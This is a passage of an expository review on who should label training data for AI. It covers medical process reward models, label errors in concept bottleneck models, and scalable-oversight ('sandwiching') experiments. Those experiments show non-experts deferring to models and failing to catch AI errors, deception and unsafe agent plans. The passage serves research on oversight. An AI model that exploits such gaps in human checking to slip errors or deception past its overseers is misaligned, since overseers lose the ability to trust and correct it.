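Mathematical step labels are no substitute for medical ones. A PRM that the ProcessBench team had trained on PRM800K flagged only 4.7% of the wrong medical steps, and the best mathematical PRM with a valid result flagged 31.7%. The medical PRM did much better on mathematics, scoring about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on PRM800K. But a mathematical PRM can miss medical errors simply because it lacks medical knowledge, so this comparison is weak evidence about professional habits.

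### Letting models overrule physicians

For MedPRMBench, three AI models reviewed each correction that physicians made to the reasoning or the labels. The team kept a correction only if at least two of the models judged it justified. Otherwise, the team dropped the whole case, which removed 1,600 of 14,981 completed annotations.

The rule is sensible because physicians make slips, and some are stricter than others. The team told the models to support corrections to the reasoning that addressed genuine errors of fact or logic, and to reject those that were too strict or a matter of preference.

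Knowledge gained in practice can easily look like a preference. Suppose a reasoning step orders a repeat scan soon after an operation, and a physician objects because nobody would act on the result that early. The guidelines may not mention this, and the step contains no false statement, so a model that learned medicine from text could reasonably classify the objection as too strict. The models on the script concordance tests had a related weakness, since they often treated a new fact as decisive when practising doctors thought it changed little.

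If each model supports a correction with probability p, and the models judge independently, the correction survives with probability:

p²(3 − 2p)

In an invented example, 1,400 of 2,000 corrections rest on textbook facts and 600 on experience. If each model supports a textbook correction 90% of the time and an experience-based one 40% of the time, 97% of the textbook corrections pass the vote but only 35% of the experience-based ones do. Experience-based corrections fall from 30% of the total to about 13%. This calculation assumes that the models err independently, whereas real models trained on similar text would tend to err together. But whenever models detect textbook errors more readily than practical ones, the vote will increase the share of textbook corrections.

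The vote never changed a physician's label, so it didn't put textbook errors into the data directly. But a PRM trained on the remaining cases would have fewer examples of physicians disagreeing with the written rules, and the test set would have fewer cases that could reveal the resulting errors.

We can't tell from the published totals how often this happened. Since a second physician had checked nearly every record, many of the 1,600 rejected corrections had probably satisfied two practising doctors. The public data include the physicians' original annotations, the model votes and the reasons for exclusion, so other physicians could judge a sample of the rejected corrections without seeing the votes. If they mostly agreed with the original reviewers, that would mean the filter has been removing clinical knowledge.

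### Guidelines in place of a physician

A year earlier, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, had dispensed with human step labels altogether. Their method is close to textbook supervision by machine:

1. A model writes 16 solutions to each medical question.
2. A search system retrieves relevant passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and research papers.
3. A larger model reads the passages, the question and the correct answer, and marks each step as right or wrong.
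4. These labels train a PRM, which also reads retrieved passages when it scores new reasoning.

The main alternative labels each step by sampling continuations from it, which penalises a sound early step if the model goes wrong later. Yun and colleagues report that their labels matched physicians' judgements more closely than labels from the sampling method did.

The resulting PRM raised the accuracy of base models by up to 13.5%. It averaged 73.5% across seven benchmarks, compared with 71.1% for MedS3, an earlier medical PRM that used sampling. The training data cost less than $20, so the approach is worth trying for a project that would otherwise have no step labels.

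Most of the benchmarks are exams or resemble them, so good results don't show whether a method that checks steps against written medical knowledge can replace practitioners. An exam question gives the relevant facts in plain language and has one correct answer. It rarely requires the candidate to interpret a colleague's hedge or guess why a note omits something. The method should do well on exam questions because examiners wrote them to test the same written knowledge.

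The evidence from less exam-like tasks is mixed. On simulated consultations based on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Med-PRM scored 54.2% and MedS3 scored 52.5% when each PRM chose the solution it scored highest. When the PRM scores were used to weight a vote among solutions, Med-PRM scored 52.5% and MedS3 scored 55.0%.

A PRM can also have high exam accuracy even if it rejects far too much. Suppose it gives every sound solution a score of 0.3 and every flawed one 0.1. It would rank the sound solutions first and get a perfect exam result, but a cut-off of 0.5 would reject every sound solution.

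Something like this may have happened with Med-PRM. When MedPRMBench tested it on chains with planted errors, it caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 39.9% of the sound ones. A student who rejects whatever the textbook doesn't explicitly support would produce the same pattern. But the test used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which may not have suited Med-PRM, and appears to have left out the retrieved passages that Med-PRM was trained to use. The result shows that exam scores are a poor guide to false alarms, but it doesn't establish that guidelines caused them.

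MedPRMBench's own PRM also shows how hard it is to tell good step labels from mediocre ones by exam scores alone. It was far more accurate at labelling steps, yet weighting a vote among 64 answers by its scores improved exam accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points over an ordinary vote. Choosing the solution it scored highest was worse than an ordinary vote in five of six comparisons.

Retrieval could in principle supply some domain conventions. Researchers have published studies of how radiologists use uncertain phrases, and a model given one while judging the atelectasis step might interpret the hedge correctly. But Med-PRM searches for passages using the question and the reasoning, which for the surgical patient would more likely return guidance on diagnosing pneumonia than a paper about radiologists' wording.

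### Errors physicians describe and notes they prefer

Physicians can also decide what counts as a step and what counts as an error, and leave the labelling to a program. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for notes that AI models write from conversations between doctors and patients.

Their PRM checks the part of the note that gives the doctor's assessment and plan. Guided by physicians, the team treated each medical problem as a step, then each sentence about it as a separate step. They also added steps for judging whether the account of each problem, and the note as a whole, is complete. Without these, a PRM could favour a short note because it contained fewer sentences that might be wrong.

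Clinical experts reviewed notes written by AI models and identified three common faults: inaccurate facts, invented content and unhelpful wording. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote examples of each, and physicians on the team inspected them. The team inserted the examples into good notes and deleted material from other notes to make them incomplete. Because the team knew where every fault was, nobody had to label the steps by hand.

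In a test on 80 conversations, the PRM picked the good note over versions with planted errors in 79 cases (98.8%). In a second test, the PRM had to identify which of three AI-written notes physicians had preferred for each of 80 conversations. It chose correctly in 45 cases (56.2%), compared with 40 for Gemini and about 27 expected from guessing.

The PRM was almost perfect at finding the errors physicians had described, but much worse at predicting which note physicians would choose. Their preferences may depend on things they left off the list of errors, such as what a colleague needs to know first or can safely be left to infer. Physicians may also disagree about which note is best, in which case no PRM could get close to 100%. The test doesn't separate these explanations. The PRM's lead over Gemini is also only five notes across 80 conversations.

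Wang and colleagues also scored each note using only the PRM's score for its final step, which represents the quality of the whole note. This method matched the physicians' preference 51.2% of the time, or on four fewer notes than multiplying the scores of all the steps. The individual steps therefore seem to add a little information about physicians' preferences, but this difference is also small.

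FaithMed also uses rubrics that clinicians designed in advance. Like annotation guidelines, these rubrics let practical knowledge inform every judgement, but only the part that the clinicians thought to write down.

Practitioners don't always apply a standard the same way either. In ER-Reason, the benchmark based on emergency department records, emergency physicians gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. This measure is strict, though, because it counts a one-point difference as disagreement.

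None of these projects trained one PRM on practitioners' step labels and another on secondhand annotators' labels for the same steps, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. MedPRMBench comes closest. To make the comparison, it would need a third version of its PRM, trained on the same chains after review by people who had studied medicine but not practised it. It would also need a test set labelled by physicians who had reviewed none of the training data.

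## Concept labels and what errors in them do to a model

Better step labels made the medical PRM better at evaluating another model's reasoning. Errors in concept labels do more direct harm, because a concept bottleneck model learns concepts from those labels and computes its own answer from those concepts.

### From image to concepts to answer

Koh and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. It works in two stages:

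1. A neural network reads the X-ray and scores ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones.
2. A smaller network takes those ten scores, and nothing else, and computes a severity grade from 0 to 3.

A person can correct the model's scores between the two stages. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she changes that score and the second stage recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the dataset's own concept labels. Replacing two of the ten scores cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

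Developers can train the two stages separately or together. Joint training minimises a combined loss:

loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

If λ is small, the first stage can produce whatever scores improve the final answer, whether or not they match the concepts. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the knee model, replacing its scores with the true concept values made its grades slightly less accurate.

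A wrong concept label can harm both the prediction and the explanation. If annotators regularly mistake image flaws for bone spurs, the first stage learns to do the same. The grade may then be too high, and the stated reason, "bone spur present", is false. An ordinary classifier that predicts the grade directly from the X-ray would avoid this error because it never uses the bone-spur labels.

### Who labels the concepts

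The knee dataset covers 4,172 patients. Two radiologists graded overall severity and joint narrowing, and a third settled certain disagreements. A single reader labelled each of the other concepts, and only for people whose X-rays met the standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, so a label of "no bone spur" can mean either that a radiologist found none or that nobody checked.

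*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes 48 skin disease concepts that two dermatologists chose from their profession's vocabulary. A dermatologist with six years' experience then labelled 3,230 images from online atlases. The team wrote no detailed definitions because dermatologists already train in these terms. An annotator who learned dermatology from a textbook would have to rely on its definitions, which describe a plaque as a raised area more than 1 cm wide but less than 1 cm high, and a nodule as at least 1 cm high. Photographs rarely show height clearly, so the definitions alone will often not be enough to tell the two apart.

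Another dermatologist checked a tenth of the atlas images and accepted 97.6% of the labels. This check covered only concepts already marked as present, so it could not reveal any that the first dermatologist had missed. When two other dermatologists labelled 300 atlas images from scratch, they agreed with the original labels 92% of the time. If that figure includes agreement that a concept was absent, chance alone would produce about 87% agreement, since images in the sample used for the first check had about three of the 48 concepts each. Kappa would then be only about 0.38.

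Some concepts take less expertise to label than others. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) sorted 13 chest X-ray concepts by who could label them. They thought a non-expert could spot a fracture or a medical device, but that identifying an enlarged heart took a nurse or physician and the hardest concepts took a radiologist. After consulting specialists, they set the relative cost of a label at 1, 3 or 10.

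They took their own training labels from radiologists' reports and counted every "uncertain" label as "absent". This trains the model to treat "pneumonia cannot be excluded" as an absence of pneumonia. In the reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied, nearly half of the mentions of pneumonia were tentative, and this rule would count them all as absent.

### Birds labelled by species

Most research on concept errors uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowd workers with no special knowledge of birds labelled the photographs for 312 features, one worker per photograph. They used some terms inconsistently. For example, one might call a belly red while another called it rufous (reddish-brown).

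Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by taking a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow received the label "black wings". They then kept the 112 features that at least ten species had after the vote. They acknowledged that the rule ignores differences between males and females and between young and adult birds, as well as body parts hidden from the camera.

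After this repair, a close-up of a crow's head carries the label "black wings" even if the wings are out of frame. The label describes the species, as a field guide would, and may not describe the photograph. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-level labels matched the original ones on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

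Some of those mismatches are crowd workers' mistakes that the vote rightly removed. But when Saralajew and colleagues kept just the labels that workers were most certain about, the match rose only to 84%. Hidden body parts and variation within species probably account for many of the mismatches, though this evidence isn't conclusive because workers can be confidently wrong.

Species-level labels also let a model recognise the species by any means and reproduce that species' list of features, which gives perfect concept accuracy without any information from the wings. To test for this shortcut, Saralajew and colleagues trained models that computed each concept score from a single small patch of the photograph, then checked where the patch was. With species-level labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With the original per-image labels,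 the figures were 59% and 46%. The model trained on species-level labels had mostly used the head, which identifies a species well, to score wings, bodies and tails.

They also tested a popular variant, the concept embedding model, which passes extra information to the second stage alongside the concept scores. Blurring the body part that a concept described lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone reading the scores would have had little sign that the part was no longer visible. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

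The repair largely replaces what is in the image with a textbook description of the class. It persists because per-image labels are a poor basis for identifying birds. A classifier given only those labels named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues do not treat 37.5% as a strict ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a yes-or-no label loses the degree to which a photograph can show a feature.

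Annotators who learned the field from textbooks could make the same substitution without any voting rule. A student who knows that a patient has pneumonia may mark the features that a textbook lists for pneumonia, including some that the patient's X-ray does not show.

### Labels flipped at random

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much wrong labels harm a model. They took the cleaned CUB labels, flipped each one with a fixed probability, and trained the model's two stages separately on the altered labels.

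| Concept labels flipped | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% |

Species accuracy fell sharply, while average concept accuracy fell only modestly. About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of that loss in concept accuracy. With 40% of labels flipped, the model predicted those concepts correctly 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all in that less accurate group.

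Park and colleagues suggest that label errors affect rare concepts most. To see why, suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a certain feature. Flipping 20% of the labels removes ten of the 50 correct "present" labels and adds 190 false ones, so only 40 of the 230 photographs labelled "present" show the feature.

Correcting every concept afterwards did not fully restore the model because its second stage had also learned from flipped labels. In the model trained on clean labels, for example, a grey back was among the most useful clues for identifying Le Conte's sparrow. The model trained with 40% of labels flipped made almost no use of that clue, so correcting it could barely change the answer.

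Joint training preserved answer accuracy but sacrificed concept accuracy. With 40% of labels flipped, the jointly trained model identified the right species 50.1% of the time, but its concept accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than chance. On AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, joint training kept answer accuracy at 81.7% while concept accuracy fell to 57.4%. A team that tracked only the answers would not have noticed that the model's explanations had become nearly worthless.

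Park and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to train the model with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights that keep the loss low even when the weights change slightly. This makes the model less sensitive to individual wrong labels. It raised species accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with clean labels, from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped.

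The second remedy applies when somebody uses the model. A person corrects the concepts with the most uncertain scores, where p is the model's probability that the concept is present:

uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting five randomly chosen concepts raised accuracy to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain raised it to 71.2%. Correcting the ten most uncertain and using the new training method raised it to 85.1%. With 40% of labels flipped, the same combination reached an accuracy of only 12.4%.

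Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the loss function. Their method draws a concept value from the model's current prediction and updates the model only if the draw differs from the label. It assumes only that the label is better than the draw, so the label need not be correct. In one test, they flipped 10% of the labels that CUB's workers were most certain of and 40% of those the workers were least certain of. The new loss reached 79.3% species accuracy on these labels, compared with 73.3% for the usual loss.

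Both teams chose at random which labels would be wrong. Park and colleagues also ran tests in which errors fell within groups of related features, such as wing colours, or spread from one concept to the next. The damage was similar, with slightly lower concept accuracy when many labels were wrong. But chance still partly determined which photographs got a wrong label in these tests. People who share a misreading get the same kind of item wrong every time, which gives the model a consistent pattern to learn.

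### A concept that is always misread

Doctors often leave a diagnosis unstated when the treatment makes it obvious. *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital note that never mentions kidney failure but lists three drugs that together point to it, including one that dialysis patients routinely take. The note supported the concept "kidney failure" according to the expert verdict, but GPT-5 rejected the concept because the note did not name the condition.

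Telling GPT-5 to count implied conditions raised the share of supported concepts it found from 24% to 50%. The researchers had chosen supported concepts that two earlier models had missed, so GPT-5 would probably do better on ordinary notes.

Suppose that annotators who learned medicine from textbooks mark kidney failure as present only when a note names it. Of 1,000 notes, 100 name it, 50 imply it through the drug list, and 850 describe patients without it. These annotators mislabel all 50 implied cases, while a second, careless group makes 50 errors scattered at random. Assume that the model learns any consistent pattern and ignores scattered errors, and that each group also labels a similar set of 1,000 test notes.

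| | Implied cases always misread | 50 random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test labels from the same annotators | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy on correct labels | 95% | 100% |
| Implied cases found | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The test ranks the worse model above the better one. The worse model learned the misreading and scores 100% because the test labels contain the same mistake, while the better model loses marks for not matching careless labels. Even with correct test labels, the worse model would score 95% despite missing a third of the patients with kidney failure.

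If the second stage uses this concept to decide whether a patient needs a lower dose of a drug, those 50 patients may get the full dose, with "no kidney failure" as part of the explanation. A physician who noticed the error could correct the concept, and the model would probably then lower the dose, because the notes labelled "present" in training did describe kidney failure.

But Park and colleagues' second remedy would not direct her to it. The model has learned that notes like these do not indicate kidney failure, so p is close to 0 and so is the uncertainty. Chauhan and colleagues use a fuller formula to choose which concept a person should check next:

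priority = α × uncertainty + β × influence on the answer − γ × cost

The formula calculates influence by averaging over the concept's possible values, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If the model is almost certain that the concept is absent, the average barely differs from the current answer, so influence, like uncertainty, is close to zero. That leaves the cost, which is highest for concepts that need a specialist. The formula would therefore give very low priority to a concept that the model confidently misreads and only a specialist could correct.

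One of Park and colleagues' smaller experiments comes close to a real test of textbook labelling. They had ChatGPT, which had learned about birds mainly from text, label CUB's features for each species. Its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. This figure probably measures overlap among features marked as present, since two lists of mostly absent features would agree far more often. Yet a model trained on ChatGPT's labels reached 68.5% species accuracy, a loss of 5.8 points. Randomly flipping 10% of the human labels had lowered accuracy by 16.6 points.

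This is probably because ChatGPT gave every photograph of a species the same list. The second stage can use a consistent list to tell one species from another, even if the list is inaccurate. The answers then stay fairly accurate even though many of the reasons are wrong. This was a single comparison with an early version of ChatGPT, but it suggests that answer accuracy is a poor way to detect consistent errors in concept labels.

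### Medically trained coders and SNOMED CT

Real annotators make both scattered and shared errors, and a study of medical coding gives some idea of the mix. SNOMED CT is a catalogue of about 300,000 codes for diseases, procedures, drugs and other clinical concepts. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018) compared how two annotators coded 20 short passages from medical records. The project recruited its annotators from physicians and final-year medical students. Two coding experts produced the reference labels after seeing the annotators' work.

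Both annotators matched the reference on 50 of the 231 phrases, only one matched it on 89, and neither matched it on 92. Professional coders may not do much better. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three coding companies chose the same concepts only 33% of the time.

Many of these disagreements had little to do with medical knowledge. SNOMED CT has one code for malignant lymphoma as a disease and another for the abnormal tissue, and the annotators could record "former smoker" with one code or a combination of two. A physician would treat such alternatives as equivalent, but in a concept bottleneck model they would split one concept into two rarer ones. Label noise seems to harm rare concepts most.

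Other errors changed the meaning. An annotator coded the shorthand "MVT qd" as a daily multivitamin, but in that record MVT stood for three cancer drugs. A cancer specialist would probably have recognised the combination, though a physician from another field might have made the same mistake. A model trained on many labels like this would report vitamins for patients receiving chemotherapy.

Neither annotator matched the reference on 92 phrases. They chose the same codes as each other on only 17 of these, so comparing their work would have exposed the other 75. But the two agreed on only 67 phrases in total, so if a project had accepted every label on which they agreed, a quarter of its accepted labels would have contradicted the reference.

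We can't tell whether those 17 shared answers reflect a common gap in medical knowledge. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues attributed most disagreements to "human issues", a category that combines missing knowledge, misread abbreviations and carelessness, and they had no feedback from the annotators to separate these causes. Asking both annotators to explain the 17 answers would have helped distinguish a common misconception from an unclear guideline.

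## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts supervising a model that knows more

An AI model might fill some of the gaps in an annotator's knowledge. The annotator who coded "MVT" as a multivitamin could have asked a model about the abbreviation, and it might have suggested the three cancer drugs. But an annotator who doesn't know the right answer may fail to notice when the model gives a wrong one.

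In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study how well people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. She called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe three roles:

- The non-experts understand the task but lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do it reliably.
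- The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it well.
- The experts can do the task and can judge whether others have done it properly.

The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts judge the result at the end. The aim is to practise now, while experts can still catch the mistakes, for a time when models know more than any expert. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book.

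Annotators who learned a field from textbooks would fill the non-expert role, but they are closer to the experts than most participants in the experiments so far. Although they lack experience with real cases, they know the field's vocabulary and rules, which should help them follow a model's explanation and catch factual errors. However, they may be less likely than laypeople to ask for help with a phrase they think they understand.

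The design also assumes that the model has the knowledge the non-experts lack. This assumption is reasonable for an abbreviation but less certain for a convention of the field.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in 2022 with ten people hired through a data-labelling company. Five answered questions from MMLU, a collection of practice exams in school, university and professional subjects. The other five answered questions about 5,000-word stories, with only five minutes per question. Everyone answered 100 questions while chatting with an Anthropic assistant and another 100 without it.

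| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone and higher than they did unaided. They asked it for individual facts before showing it the whole question, or asked it separately whether each possible answer was true or false and looked for contradictions. They came to trust the facts it gave but not its long chains of reasoning.

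The conditions were fairly favorable to the participants, who saw the correct answer after each question and so could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant in each group, because both outscored the assistant without its help and so didn't count as non-experts for the experiment. Even with this feedback, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When the group's combined answer to an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

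Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. Some of the gain may therefore have come from participants answering for themselves when they knew the subject and accepting the assistant's answer when they didn't. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to spot a bad argument.

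### Looking things up

An annotator can also search the web, but that can help very little. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would give 25%. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting problems they identified in retrospect.

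GPQA's outsiders had no AI assistant, so the experiment tested their ability to look things up rather than to supervise a model. The specialists included doctoral students, and the questions resemble a very hard exam, so the gap between the two groups mainly reflects whether they had studied the field. A student labelling material from their own subject would probably do much better than the outsiders did.

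Models have since become very good at GPQA questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page in September 2026, with 95.45% on a subset of 198 questions, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on it because scores are so high. The subset keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so this score isn't directly comparable with the experts' 65%. Still, an annotator with a question of this kind would now do far better to ask a good model than to spend half an hour searching, though knowing when to disagree with the model is harder.

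### Knowing the model's answer in advance

Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments. They chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban because few participants would know the answers. Each question had two options. The model answered three quarters of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. This gave them no significant advantage overall, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

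Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the chat and gave arguments for it. In another 40, participants noticed a contradiction in the model's responses or worked out the correct answer from information in them. A model that is consistently wrong would not produce contradictions for participants to notice.

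The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts had judged that only about 40% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

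Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and verifying these may have made the conclusion seem more reliable.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they averaged 73% too. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, though two others did very badly. Ten people are too few to prove that seeing the model's answers held anyone back, but their results give no sign that it helped.

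Annotators who label steps always see the model's reasoning, because they can't judge a step without reading it. A fluent explanation of why an opacity is probably pneumonia may influence them before they have looked at the report themselves.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

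On those difficult sentences, the team compared nine kinds of help with no help. Only one significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individuals. It showed people the AI's search results and quotations from the sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence scored 79.3%, against 71.3% without it. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

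Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the verdict was right. But it made people significantly less accurate when the verdict was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve.

In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at fact-checking, and evidence no longer improved their scores. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their scores. A project that tests a form of assistance on new annotators should therefore test it again once they have some experience.

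Quotations work well for fact-checking because a good source can often show whether a sentence is true, but a textbook passage on pneumonia won't show whether a radiologist's hedge was routine. Ten earlier reports in which the same radiologist wrote "cannot be excluded", together with what each patient turned out to have, might be more useful. This would give a student a few of the cases they lack without telling them what to conclude. None of these experiments tried giving annotators this kind of evidence.

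### Help that removes useful disagreement

Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by accepting the AI's verdict where it was confident and using a vote among people who had evidence for the rest. This is human-AI complementarity, in which people and models make different mistakes and do better together than either does alone.

Gains from combining people's judgments with a model's have been hard to repeat on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected answers from more than 420 laypeople on 1,886 questions, including GPQA questions and tests of spotting deception. Combining these answers with those of GPT-5-mini raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions these were.

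Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had got right. The gain was small and not statistically significant on the questions it had got wrong, where a human check would be most valuable.

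The largest of these studies found that help could make people worse at correcting the model. For Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 416 people answered 3,957 questions about matters such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. In one condition, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Converted to counts per 1,000 questions, the results were:

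| Questions people answered correctly | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Of 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| Of 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| Total | 625 | 617 |

The totals barely differ, but the aided people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors than the unaided people did. If a referee always picked the correct answer when either Sonnet or the people had it, the referee would score 78.0% with the unaided people (653 + 127) and 72.4% with the aided ones.

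Shi and colleagues hoped that showing people several candidate answers would help them notice when the top-ranked one was wrong, and hid the ranking to avoid steering them. This didn't work well. On one deception test, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time. The study didn't establish cause, so something else may explain some of the difference. The same pattern appeared with a second form of help, which used Gemini. Accuracy on the model's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

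One task resembles step labelling because people had to judge whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Without help, they recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. With the two forms of help, they recognised 81.2% and 84.9%, while their accuracy on safe plans improved. If step labels followed the same pattern, annotators with help would flag fewer correct steps as wrong but miss more errors.

### When the non-expert is the authority

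Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, report much better results on a different kind of task: helping people who can't write software specify a website in professional detail. Their system splits the job into a tree of small decisions. For each one, the user can choose or rank options, or answer "don't know" or "don't care". Specifications written by Gemini 2.5 Pro met 55.4% of the user's requirements with this system, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary conversation.

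Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users, with another language model judging the specifications. Only one real non-expert used the system to write specifications, on ten cases. That person's specifications also improved as the person answered more questions.

More real users would make the result more convincing, but it still might not carry over to step labels. People who want a website are the authorities on what they want, even if they need help expressing it. A student isn't an authority on whether a step about atelectasis is sound, and breaking the question into smaller choices can't draw out knowledge the student doesn't have.

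### From answers to steps

Most of these experiments scored final answers or overall verdicts, so an annotator could score well and still label steps badly. For example, a student might agree that the surgical patient probably has atelectasis but mark the step as incorrect because it doesn't explain how the airways closed. The student would get full marks in an experiment that scored only the diagnosis.

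In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%, which was better than the average participant. Deferring to the model has a different effect on step labels, because the annotator is judging the model's own work. An annotator who trusts the model completely will mark every step as sound. If one step in ten is wrong, they will get 90% of the labels right but catch no errors, and a PRM trained on those labels will learn to approve everything.

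A second model could help check the first, but the two might make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means two sources are wrong on exactly the same questions. Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. An annotator who consults a second model may therefore get a less independent opinion than they expect.

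Breaking a problem into parts can leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each question into about nine smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and pass the rest to people. This helped with some factual and reading questions, but on the deception tests every final answer was wrong. For a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Someone checking the atelectasis step this way might get sensible questions about fever and white-cell counts but none about what the radiologist meant by the hedge.

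Jain and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their work. They counted help as misleading when the AI's final verdict was wrong, without checking whether its intermediate steps were sound. Some of the evidence behind a wrong verdict may have been good, which could be why the misleading help did people no harm.

FindTheFlaws, a 2025 collection from a team that included Recchia, would allow a more direct test. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, and contain long solutions in which experts have either confirmed the reasoning or marked specific errors. Researchers could ask students to find the errors with and without a model's help, then compare their marks with the experts'. This would measure misses and false alarms at each step. But the medical questions come from exams, so their solutions might contain few errors that only a practitioner would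 notice. The test would need some solutions based on real hospital notes, with steps that depend on a hedge or an unstated assumption.

### A model that read the same books

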